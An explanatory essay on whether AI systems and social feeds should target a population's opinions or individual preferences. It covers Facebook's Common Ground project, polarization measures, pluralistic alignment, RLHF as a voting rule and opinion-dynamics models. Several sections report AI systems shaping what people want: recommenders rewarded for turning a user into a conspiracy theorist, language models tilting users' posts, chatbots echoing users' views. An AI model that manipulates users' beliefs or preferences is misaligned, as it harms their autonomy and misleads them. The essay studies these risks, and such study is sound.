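# Should AI systems optimize the opinions of a population instead of individual preferences?

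## What would it mean to optimize a population's opinions?

Social media feeds, chatbots and AI tools that mediate disputes influence what millions of people believe and how they regard their opponents. The companies that build them mostly use an individual-preference objective, meaning they score a system by how well it gives each user what that user wants, as measured by clicks, stated wishes or considered judgement. A company could instead set a population-level target, such as less hostility between political parties, and design the system to meet it by changing what individuals see or hear. Facebook's staff and executives argued over this choice in 2017 and 2018.

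### Facebook's Common Ground project

Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, reconstructed the episode for the Wall Street Journal from internal documents and accounts from people who knew the work. At the time, Facebook relied on engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the clicks, replies and viewing time they are likely to get. In a 2018 presentation, one team told senior executives that "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". In 2016, a company sociologist, Monica Lee, had reported that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups.

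The company's response included a task force named Common Ground. Its data scientists noticed that some groups, often those built around a hobby, brought people of different backgrounds together constructively, while others seemed to make members want to fight or demonize outsiders. They proposed that when two members of a parenting group argued about vaccination, the moderators could open a temporary subgroup for the argument or limit how often members posted about it. They also wanted the recommendation algorithm to suggest a wider range of groups than a user would ordinarily encounter.

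The team decided not to police opinions, stop conflict or keep people from forming communities. "We're explicitly not going to build products that attempt to change people's beliefs," its members wrote in 2018. They wanted products that would help people better understand and empathize with the other side, but warned that this might lower engagement and would require Facebook to "take a moral stance".

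Facebook's new Integrity Teams found the same problem while working on spam, clickbait and fake accounts. Under the engagement metrics, a user who reacted to 1,500 items had far more influence on the algorithms than one who reacted to 15, and the hyperactive accounts were much more partisan than average. A proposal called Sparing Sharing would have reduced the spread of content that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. Content popular on the far right and far left would have lost the most reach, and middle-of-the-road users would have gained influence.

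Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, was central to vetting these proposals. People familiar with his comments said he called the efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic". He and others also worried about the effect on conservative publishers. Staff had found more accounts and publishers on the far right than on the far left in the United States, so even a politically neutral rule against clickbait headlines reduced conservative speech more in aggregate. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the newsfeed Integrity Team, said the effect was the opposite in other countries.

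Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved Sparing Sharing but cut its weighting by 80%. In September 2018 managers told the newsfeed staff that priorities were shifting "away from societal good to individual value". If users wanted to see or post hostile material about groups they disliked, Facebook would not suppress it unless it broke a rule, and Common Ground disbanded.

Facebook published a rebuttal, *Investments to Fight Polarization*, the day after the article appeared. In it, Rosen, the company's vice-president for integrity, wrote that the Journal had "wilfully ignored critical facts" and had built its case on "a couple of isolated initiatives we decided against". He said the company had moved posts from friends and family above news in 2018, restricted recommendations of groups that broke its rules, removed hate speech and paid more attention to misinformation through outside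 fact-checkers. He defended the internal review, nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies", as an answer to complaints that technology companies did not foresee unintended uses of their products.

Rosen disputes what the rejected proposals imply about the company's commitment, but he does not deny that executives rejected them. Most of his examples are rules against particular kinds of content, which a company can enforce without measuring whether its users dislike each other less. The Journal's account also has a weakness, because the phrase about "individual value" comes from people who were in the room and not from a document. Facebook later contested the premise as well. According to BuzzFeed News, two of its executives wrote in an internal paper that research did not generally support the story that Facebook drives polarization, and a company researcher suggested that polarization could be a good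 thing.

### Preferences, opinions and attitudes

Common Ground's members ruled out changing beliefs and in the same document planned to change feelings. Judging whether that was consistent requires distinguishing preferences, opinions and attitudes. A preference is a ranking of options, such as one candidate, policy or chatbot answer over another. An opinion is a position on a question, such as that the minimum wage should rise. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable disposition towards something, such as warmth towards a party. (Political scientists often use "political attitudes" for opinions on policy as well.) The three can differ in one person, who may think that the minimum wage should rise, dislike the party that opposes raising it, and prefer a feed with no politics.

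A nudge changes how options are presented to alter behaviour predictably, without removing any option or greatly changing incentives. Common Ground's wider group suggestions would have been a nudge because users could have ignored them, but deleting a post is not a nudge because it removes an option.

An opinion distribution describes how many members of a population hold each position on a question. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) represent it as a histogram and show that "polarization" can refer to at least nine different features of it. Suppose ten residents in each of three towns rate a proposed tax from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour).

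| Town | Ratings | Average | Range | Mean distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | two at 4, six at 5, two at 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | five at 1, five at 9 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| C | one at 1, eight at 5, one at 9 | 5 | 8 | 0.8 |

The towns have the same average rating, so averages alone would not distinguish them. B and C are equally polarized if we measure range, which is the gap between the two most extreme residents, but B is five times as polarized as C if we measure mean distance from the average. Bramson and colleagues also describe a measure called coverage, which counts a population as more polarized when it occupies fewer positions. A town where everybody gave the tax a 5 would be as polarized as possible by that measure. An instruction to "reduce polarization" therefore needs to specify the measure.

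These are all versions of ideological polarization, which is how far apart people's positions on issues are, or how much they cluster. Affective polarization is dislike of the other political side compared with one's own. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, treat the two as distinct because people can dislike the other party without holding extreme opinions, and in some settings the dislike grows while differences on issues shrink. But they also cite experiments that link the two, in which making a candidate look more liberal or more conservative changed how warmly people felt toward the candidate.

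Researchers usually measure affective polarization with the feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which respondents rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The measure is a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other party. Iyengar and colleagues found that the average gap in the American National Election Study, a long-running survey, rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016. Most of the rise came from colder ratings of the other party. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that the average rating of the other party in interviews was 48 in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024.

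There are two problems with using this number as an AI system's goal. First, a low rating indicates coolness but, as Good Authority points out, doesn't by itself establish hatred. Respondents may also be rating party leaders rather than their neighbours. Second, the gap can narrow for the wrong reason. Between 2012 and 2016, it fell because people had cooled towards their own party.

### Representing, aggregating and changing opinion

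Much recent work on AI and public opinion has a different purpose from Common Ground's, although the vocabulary overlaps. One purpose is to represent the spread of opinion in a system's answers. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Under what researchers call Overton pluralism, a chatbot lays out the range of positions that people actually hold. Under steerable pluralism it answers faithfully from a stated perspective, for example one that puts access for people with limited mobility first. Under distributional pluralism its answers match the population's shares: if 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should produce those answers in those proportions. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

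P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people in reference group g who give that answer.

This work adjusts the model to match people's opinions. The method in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) only estimates what the public thinks, although the paper calls the "population-level opinion distribution" the "alignment target", which sounds like a plan to steer the public. Steering the public would mean changing P_H itself.

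Wu and Bodhwani's warning that an accurate overall figure can hide errors about groups still applies to steering. They imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people choose an option and one in which 20% do. A model that swapped the two percentages would still get the overall figure of 50% right. Similarly, if a system pushed half of a population up a scale and the other half down by the same amount, the average wouldn't change, so an auditor who watched only the average would miss the shift.

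A second purpose is to aggregate people's preferences to choose a policy, whether a law or a rule for how a chatbot behaves. Elections do this, and the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback does too, though less visibly. Annotators compare two answers and pick the better one, and developers fit a scoring model to those choices and train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that where annotators disagree, this procedure acts as a voting rule. With unlimited data and a scoring model that can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

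Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Sixty annotators prefer A to each rival, so its Borda score is 0.6. Only 40 prefer B to A, but all 100 prefer B to C, so B's score averages 0.7. Training then favours B, although a majority prefers A to B. Many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority winner. This ranks answers by the number of contests they win, so A wins. The choice of rule therefore decides whether training favours a compromise or the majority's choice. Developers can also collect preferences about principles. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) discusses collective constitutional AI, which uses public input to write the list of values that guides a model, and notes that the process has no formal guarantees from voting theory.

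Each of these rules takes people's preferences as input and succeeds if it combines them well. It doesn't need to change anyone's mind. A public could vote on whether a feed should be designed to reduce hostility. The vote would aggregate preferences, but the feed itself would be an attempt to change its users' attitudes.

Optimizing a population's opinions means scoring a system by what people end up thinking or feeling, whether or not they asked to change. For instance, a company might rate its system by the average thermometer gap a year later. A company that adds up the satisfaction of a billion users has no such population-level target, because it is still optimizing individual preferences, only on a very large scale.

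### Content, shape and relations

A target for a population's opinions can concern their content, their shape, or the relations between the people who hold them. In town B, five residents rate the tax at 1 and five rate it at 9. A system that persuaded everyone to move up one point would change the content. The camps would be at 2 and 10 and the average would rise to 6, but the town would be as divided as before. A system that halved everyone's distance from the average would change the shape, moving the camps to 3 and 7 and leaving the average at 5. Consensus is one target for the shape of opinion. Another is preserving or widening the spread of views, which conflicts with consensus.

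Relations are the hostility or trust between people. If the two camps in town B rate each other at 20 degrees on the thermometer, and at 40 a year later, relations have improved even if no one has changed position on the tax. Bridging-based ranking aims to improve relations by favouring items likely to raise understanding or trust between groups that usually disagree. One way to improve relations is to correct what people believe about each other. *Bridging Systems* (2023) describes a case in which people's beliefs about others' beliefs change while their own beliefs stay the same.

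A population can sort itself into more hostile camps without any change in its distribution of opinions, so a histogram of those opinions would not show the shift. Iyengar and colleagues report that partisans whose ideology matches their party's have become more hostile to the other side without necessarily changing their positions. More Americans have become partisans of this kind over the past 50 years, as liberals gathered in one party and conservatives in the other.

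Common Ground's position looks coherent in these terms, because its members disclaimed targets for content and adopted one for relations. So "we do not change beliefs" and "we are trying to change the population" can both be true of the same product. This does not answer Kaplan's complaint, because a person may object to someone managing their feelings about opponents as much as their views on tax. Sparing Sharing is harder to classify. It was meant to limit spam and coordinated manipulation, but it would have given moderate users more weight in what everyone read, which could have affected content and shape too.

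### Effects without a target

A system can affect content, shape and relations even if its builders don't target any of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* attributes platforms' role in political conflict largely to incidental decisions that companies made for business reasons. Facebook's engineers, for example, had optimized for attention, and in 2018 one of the company's teams warned that the result was driving people apart.

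*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that a feed algorithm can change the content of people's opinions. The researchers randomly assigned US users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an index of views on policy and current politics 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no detectable effect on affective polarization. Switching the algorithm off for people already using it did not reverse the shift, which the researchers attribute to users continuing to follow the accounts it led them to. The experiment cannot show what anyone at X intended, but an earlier study found that the feed favoured right-wing content in 2016, under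 different owners.

Writing tools can also tilt content. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with explicit instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. They scored each text before and after, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models shifted posts in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. These shifts correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly, but on atheism the posts moved in the opposite direction to those opinions. A company that tested its model by asking for its opinions could therefore miss how the model was shifting users' posts.

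The evidence on shape is more indirect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that ten models changed their stance on political topics in response to a user's terminology, premises or declared ideology, usually towards the user's side. People who start from opposite positions may then get different information from the same chatbot, which could preserve or widen their disagreement. However, the paper tested only the models' answers, not what users came to believe.

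## Why not simply serve each person's preferences?

The case for serving individual preferences is that users usually know their own tastes better than a company does, and that a company following those tastes does not have to decide what a society should think or feel. Critics argue that this objective leaves out harm to other people and what people want for their society, treats clicks as preferences, and rewards systems for changing what people want. Each criticism is a reason to change the objective, but not necessarily to a population-level target.

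### Costs to other people

Economists use the term externality for a cost that one person's choice imposes on others. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, and each can publish one hostile post about the opposing political party. The author gains 2 units of satisfaction from the attention. The post also makes debate slightly worse for the other 999 users, at a cost of 0.003 units each. Its overall effect is

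2 − (999 × 0.003) = −0.997

so each post loses about 1 unit. The author bears none of that cost and therefore gains by posting, whatever the others do. If all 1,000 users post, each gains 2 units from their own post, loses 2.997 from everyone else's, and ends up worse off than if nobody had posted.

There is good evidence that hostile posts attract attention. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that users were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that mentioning opponents predicted sharing much better than emotional language did. The harm to everyone else is harder to establish. A loss of 0.003 units is too small for a user to notice when rating a single post, so a satisfaction survey would miss it. The total harm also depends on how many people the post affects. At 0.003 units each,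 it does more harm than good only if it affects at least 667 other people.

A defender of individual preferences can reply that these harms still fall on individuals. A company could estimate the harm to every user, subtract it from the author's gain and demote any post with a negative total, without deciding how hostile a population should be. A hostility target would sometimes give a different result. If an author gained 4 units from the same post, the total would be about +1 and the post would keep its reach, but a company trying to minimize hostility would demote it anyway. So the example supports counting harm to third parties. It supports a hostility target only if hostility is the best available proxy for that harm, perhaps because a company can measure hostility with surveys but cannot trace a lost friendship to a particular post.

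### Clicks and considered preferences

Engagement-based ranking treats what users do as evidence of what they want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" and those that people report "stated". Platforms have a financial reason to rank by behaviour. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains that most of their revenue comes from advertising and depends on users viewing and clicking on ads.

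Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model of choice that many AI systems use to infer preferences from behaviour. It gives the probability that a person makes choice c as

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the value the person can expect from c, and β is how reliably they pick the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best. The model allows for mistakes, but only random ones. If people habitually click on posts that anger them, a system built on this model will infer that they value those posts.

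*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how far clicks and stated preferences diverge on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one in standard deviations, which measure how much the chronological timelines varied between users.

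| Outcome | Algorithm compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility in tweets towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

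Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Users in the audit slightly preferred its selection overall to the chronological feed, so clicks carry some information about what people want. But users liked the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each user, they scored about 20 tweets, giving a tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, sad and anxious than those in the engagement feed, and they made readers happier. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of this last improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about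 as common as before, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the engagement feed.

The small pool of tweets may partly explain this result. The engagement algorithm had selected about half of them, so polite posts from political opponents may have been rare. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the audit measured immediate reactions, which may not last.

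Milli and colleagues also changed the simulated feed so that, when a user had given several tweets the same score, it favoured the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side. A company could therefore pursue some social goals without overriding users' stated preferences.

The audit mainly supports a better individual objective, though asking users has limits too. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* summarizes an experiment by Burton and colleagues in which a personalized engagement feed left participants with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other feed tested. Participants still rated it as more "insightful". Each feed contained only three posts, but the finding suggests that a company that chose its algorithm by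 user ratings could pick the one that misinformed people most.

### Preferences that the system changes

We also learn less from asking users what they want if the system has already changed their preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP).

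A dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) extends a standard model in which a system acts in steps. At step t, the world is in state s_t, the system takes action a_t, and the world moves to state s_t+1. A reward function R scores the step, and training searches for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score. In the standard model R is fixed, which amounts to assuming that the person's preferences are too. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state, θ_t, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions at step t. The score becomes R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), so the same action can score well under one θ and badly under another. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

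Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him one or do nothing. Bob rates the first one at -100 points, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at 100. If the original Bob rates doing nothing at 0, showing him a conspiracy theory at every step scores the same as doing nothing after two steps and 100 points higher after three. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while the influenced Bob would want it to show them every time. Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous" because no policy is best by the standards of every person Bob might become.

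Now suppose a company trains a recommender to maximize Bob's clicks over time, on the assumption that his preferences are fixed. Each click comes from Bob as he is at that moment, so the system is in fact maximizing

Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

with a potentially different judge at each step. It can raise this total by giving Bob what he wants or by changing what he wants, and the training rewards both equally. Nobody at the company has to intend the change.

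Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then its best policy over a long enough period is to change the person. Planning over a shorter period does not reliably remove the problem. A system that looks only one step ahead will use clickbait, because it earns a click now and loses the user's trust later, while a system that looks further ahead may learn to avoid it.

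Designers could instead specify which of a person's changing preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so. A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows some of the flaws in these approaches. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but if an AI assistant encouraged him to become one, he would come to hate it.

| Notion of alignment | Whose preferences count | Problem |
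|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Rewards manipulating Bob even over a single step, because his original objection no longer counts |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks those preferences in, and keeps Derek writing poetry after he has come to hate it |
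| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, provided the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often too cautious to allow anything but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step, ignoring later ones | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
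| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone must decide which set is correct, and the system can still influence people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often too cautious to allow anything but inaction |

ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", permits a policy only if its expected score is at least as high as that of inaction under every θ the person could reach. It then selects a permitted policy whose score can't be raised under one θ without lowering it under another. In Bob's case, a policy must do at least as well as inaction by the preferences of both the original Bob and the influenced Bob, who wants more conspiracy theories, and only doing nothing meets that requirement.

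The mathematics also doesn't determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. Bob's scores could equally describe a reluctant student who comes to value her lessons. Someone has to judge that education is a good way to change a person and that exposure to conspiracy theories is a bad one.

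This undermines the idea that a company can avoid such judgements by following its users' preferences. It gives less support to a population-level target, because groups can be influenced too. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could be adapted to a group's combined preferences. If a company asked the public every year whether it approved of the feed's target, approval that the feed had influenced would be no more reassuring than the influenced Bob's. A population-level target would also make influence the system's purpose rather than a side effect. Limiting how far a system may change people is a more direct remedy, although a limit as strict as ParetoUD could rule out almost any way of ranking a feed.

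### Governing how preferences form

Two proposals from 2026 try to set less restrictive limits. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that designers should regulate how a system affects the way preferences develop over time, since people form preferences partly through using technology and no design is neutral. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, which can conflict within one person. They consider a system's influence acceptable only if the person's values remain coherent, grounded in accurate information and protected from manipulation. The person must also endorse those values on reflection, and the influence must leave the person better able to act under uncertainty.

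These criteria would rule out much of what happens to Bob, because conspiracy theories are poorly grounded in evidence. They help less with questions that facts do not settle. If a feed gradually makes someone more or less religious, they may sincerely endorse their new views on reflection, but they might also have endorsed the views they would otherwise have held.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, consider a whole population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a model M of its user's values V and updates it at every step:

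M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

When λ is low, the assistant's model of its user updates slowly after the user changes. The assistant also pulls the user's value, V, towards its model, M, by α(M − V), where α is the strength of its influence. For instance, if a user has moved from 0.2 to 0.8 on some value, but the assistant's model is still at 0.2 and α is 0.1, the pull is 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.06, back towards the user's old value.

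Users' values in the model also respond to their neighbours, random exploration and changing social conditions. Tomašev and colleagues found that when α is fixed and strong, people can adapt too slowly to new conditions, which they call "value lock-in". An assistant and its user can also keep agreeing with each other while the values of both become poorly suited to the world around them. Users keep using the assistant because they trust one that agrees with them.

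These results come from equations and simulations that assume assistants pull people towards their past values. If that assumption is right, millions of assistants could each serve their user faithfully and together slow a society's moral change, without anyone choosing that outcome. This is a reason to monitor populations as well as individuals. But Tomašev and colleagues favour letting the alignment of assistants adapt over time, which does not require anyone to decide what the population should believe.

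### Preferences about society

People also have preferences about the society they live in, and a feed that serves each user separately cannot satisfy all of those preferences. A user who wants public debate to be less hostile can mute hostile accounts, but the hostility will continue in everyone else's feed.

Surveys suggest that this wish is common. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (Rathje, Robertson et al., 2024) surveyed 511 people representative of the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants thought that divisive content, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but should not, and that accurate, nuanced and educational content should go viral but was unlikely to. Most participants shared these views, which were only weakly related to their politics or how much they used social media.

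There is less evidence that people want more opposing views. *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs international surveys on AI, reports that 77.4% of chatbot users agreed that AI systems should offer alternative viewpoints or corrective information when users discuss inaccurate topics. But people who want errors corrected may not want to hear opposing views about values, and 37% named "validation and understanding" as a main benefit of using AI. Verasight's *Social media feeds often include a mix of viewpoints* reports that, of 1,000 US adults surveyed in April 2024, 66% said they normally saw a mix of like-minded and opposing content on social media, and 28% said they mostly saw like-minded content. These answers describe what people saw rather than what they wanted, but they suggest that many people who support a diverse feed may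 believe they already have one.

People may also answer differently when asked about a whole feed than when asked about individual posts. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality information but engaged with low-quality posts. When asked to design a news feed for an imaginary person, the participants prioritized accuracy and diversity, and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed to maximize engagement. Milli and colleagues' users, by contrast, judged one tweet at a time, and their choices reduced the number of tweets from the other political side. The two groups are hard to compare, because Kim and colleagues' sample was small and excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences. Still, a company that asked users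 only about individual posts could miss a sincere wish for a more varied feed.

Of the four arguments, this one best supports a collective goal, because no user can make public debate less divisive by changing their own settings. But participants in the survey by Rathje, Robertson and colleagues only said what platforms should amplify, not that platforms should try to change how people feel about each other. A company could satisfy them by showing everyone less divisive content, even if nobody's attitudes changed.

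Preferences about other people's feeds can also be malicious. If a majority wanted nobody to see posts by a religious minority, an objective that included every preference about society would include that one too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list anti-social preferences among the known difficulties of aligning AI with what people want. A collective goal therefore needs a rule for which preferences to exclude, and adding up the preferences cannot provide it.

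### How far better individual objectives can go

Several changes would improve on ranking by engagement without setting any target for the population. The most developed is to ask users about posts and use their answers in ranking. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and that using these predictions can improve retention. Platforms still rank mainly by engagement because clicks are plentiful and survey answers are rare. Another change is to reduce the influence of extreme users. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a feed designed to do this cut exposure to toxic content while preserving enjoyment.

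Another option is to give users more control. Kim and colleagues' review of earlier research found that people often struggle to use such controls and do not understand how their actions affect what they see. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed participants identical posts from a fictional platform and offered half of the participants a filter. The offer made people more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose the filter rated the posts as more hostile than did similar people who had not been offered it. The researchers think the choice raised participants' expectations.

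Neither surveys nor controls would solve the problem of the 1,000 users. Somebody who enjoys attacks on the other party will rate them highly and leave the filter off, even though the harm falls on other people. A company could address this without making the population's attitudes its main objective. It could break ties in favour of less hostile posts, as Milli and colleagues did, or serve individual preferences but cancel any change to the algorithm that widened the gap on the feeling thermometer. The second policy would use a population-level measure only as a limit on harm, so it would not give the company a reason to keep reducing hostility.

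Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences as the standard. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, some of which have no common scale, so neither one person's preferences nor a population's total can determine how an AI system should behave. They propose that each system follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. A news feed's standards might forbid it to provoke users for profit, however often they clicked, or to covertly promote a political opinion, even if every user shared it. This would avoid scoring a system by what its users come to think, but people who disagree about politics would have to agree on what a feed is for.

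## Can a population's opinions be modelled and steered?

A company with a population-level target has to predict how changing its feed will change what people think. Researchers often study this with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, published in 1990, which describes how people's opinions change as they hear from one another. Algorithms based on it can calculate which changes to a network would bring a population's opinions closer together. How well the results apply to a company's own users depends on whether the company can measure the model's inputs and whether people influence each other as the model assumes.

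### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

The model represents a person's position on a question as a number, for example from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). Person i has an innate opinion, s_i, which never changes, and an expressed opinion, x_i, which does. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, describe the innate opinion as the one a person would hold without any outside influence. At each step, everyone averages their innate opinion with the opinions they have just heard:

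x_i(t+1) = λ_i s_i + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here λ_i is person i's stubbornness, which ranges from 0 for someone who only copies the people around them to 1 for someone who ignores everyone else. The weight w_ij is the share of the social influence on person i that comes from person j, so each person's shares add up to 1.

If everyone is at least slightly stubborn, opinions settle at a single equilibrium, as *Opinion Dynamics Incorporating Higher-Order Interactions* (2021) explains. In matrix form it is

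x* = (I − (I − Λ)W)⁻¹ Λs

where W contains the influence shares, Λ has the stubbornness values on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. People usually still differ at equilibrium, because their innate opinions keep pulling them back.

### Two groups

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, A and B. Members of A have an innate opinion of 0.2 and a stubbornness of 0.2. Members of B have an innate opinion of 0.8 and a stubbornness of 0.5. Each group gets 10% of its social influence from the other group and the rest from its own members.

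In the first round, group A hears an average opinion of (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.26 and moves to (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0.26) = 0.248. Group B hears an average of 0.74 and moves to 0.77. After many rounds, the groups settle at 0.36 and 0.76. The table shows what happens if a company changes the feed so that people hear more from the other group, or nothing at all.

| Influence from the other group | Group A | Group B | Gap | Average |
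|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.360 | 0.760 | 0.400 | 0.560 |
| 30% | 0.488 | 0.728 | 0.240 | 0.608 |

Raising the share from 10% to 30% narrows the gap by 40%, but it also moves the average towards group B. At equilibrium, each group's distance from its innate opinion is

((1 − λ) / λ) × c × gap

where c is the share of influence from the other group. The first factor is 4 for group A and 1 for group B, so A always moves four times as far. At 10%, group B's innate opinion accounts for 60% of the population's average. At 30% it accounts for 68%, although the groups are the same size and the company has treated them identically.

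A company that sets a target only for the gap between groups can therefore shift the average opinion too. It could prevent this by exposing the groups to each other unequally. If group A got 25% of its influence from group B, and B got 50% from A, they would settle at 0.44 and 0.68. The gap would again be 0.24, but the average would stay at 0.56. Members of B would then hear twice as much from their opponents as members of A did, and might well object. When groups differ in stubbornness, a company that wants to narrow the gap must choose between equal exposure and an unchanged average.

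### How the model measures division

Most of the optimization research uses a simpler version of the model in which influence is mutual. The innate opinion has a weight of 1, and w_ij is the strength of the tie between two people instead of a share:

z_i = (s_i + Σ_j w_ij z_j) / (1 + Σ_j w_ij)

The equilibrium is z = (I + L)⁻¹s, where L is the network's Laplacian, a matrix that records who is tied to whom and how strongly. Stubbornness is no longer a separate trait, because a person with more ties gives less weight to their innate opinion. Ties also pull equally in both directions, so the average expressed opinion always equals the average innate opinion. An algorithm built on this version could not detect the shift towards group B, because the version's assumptions rule it out.

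Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, use two measures of division:

Polarization: P = Σ_i (z_i − z̄)²

Disagreement: D = Σ w_ij (z_i − z_j)², added up over all ties

Polarization depends on everyone's distance from the average opinion, while disagreement counts only differences between connected people. In one example, three people have innate opinions of 0, 0 and 1, and a recommender can connect one pair of them.

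| Tie | Expressed opinions | Polarization | Disagreement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two who agree | 0, 0, 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Between two who disagree | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.333 |

The first tie creates no disagreement but leaves polarization unchanged, while the second creates some disagreement and reduces polarization by two-thirds.

Chitra and Musco also note that P + 2D + C stays the same however a company rearranges the network, where C is the sum of the squared differences between people's expressed and innate opinions. In the three-person example, C rises from 0 to 0.222 when the two people who disagree are connected. So in this model, a company can reduce polarization and disagreement together only by getting people to express opinions further from their innate ones. Those people may have persuaded each other or stopped saying what they think, and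 the model does not distinguish between the two.

### Redesigning the network

Musco and colleagues asked which network would minimize P + D if the total strength of its ties stayed the same. Giving the two measures equal weight makes the problem convex, so an algorithm can reliably find the best answer, but this doesn't mean a society should consider P and D equally bad.

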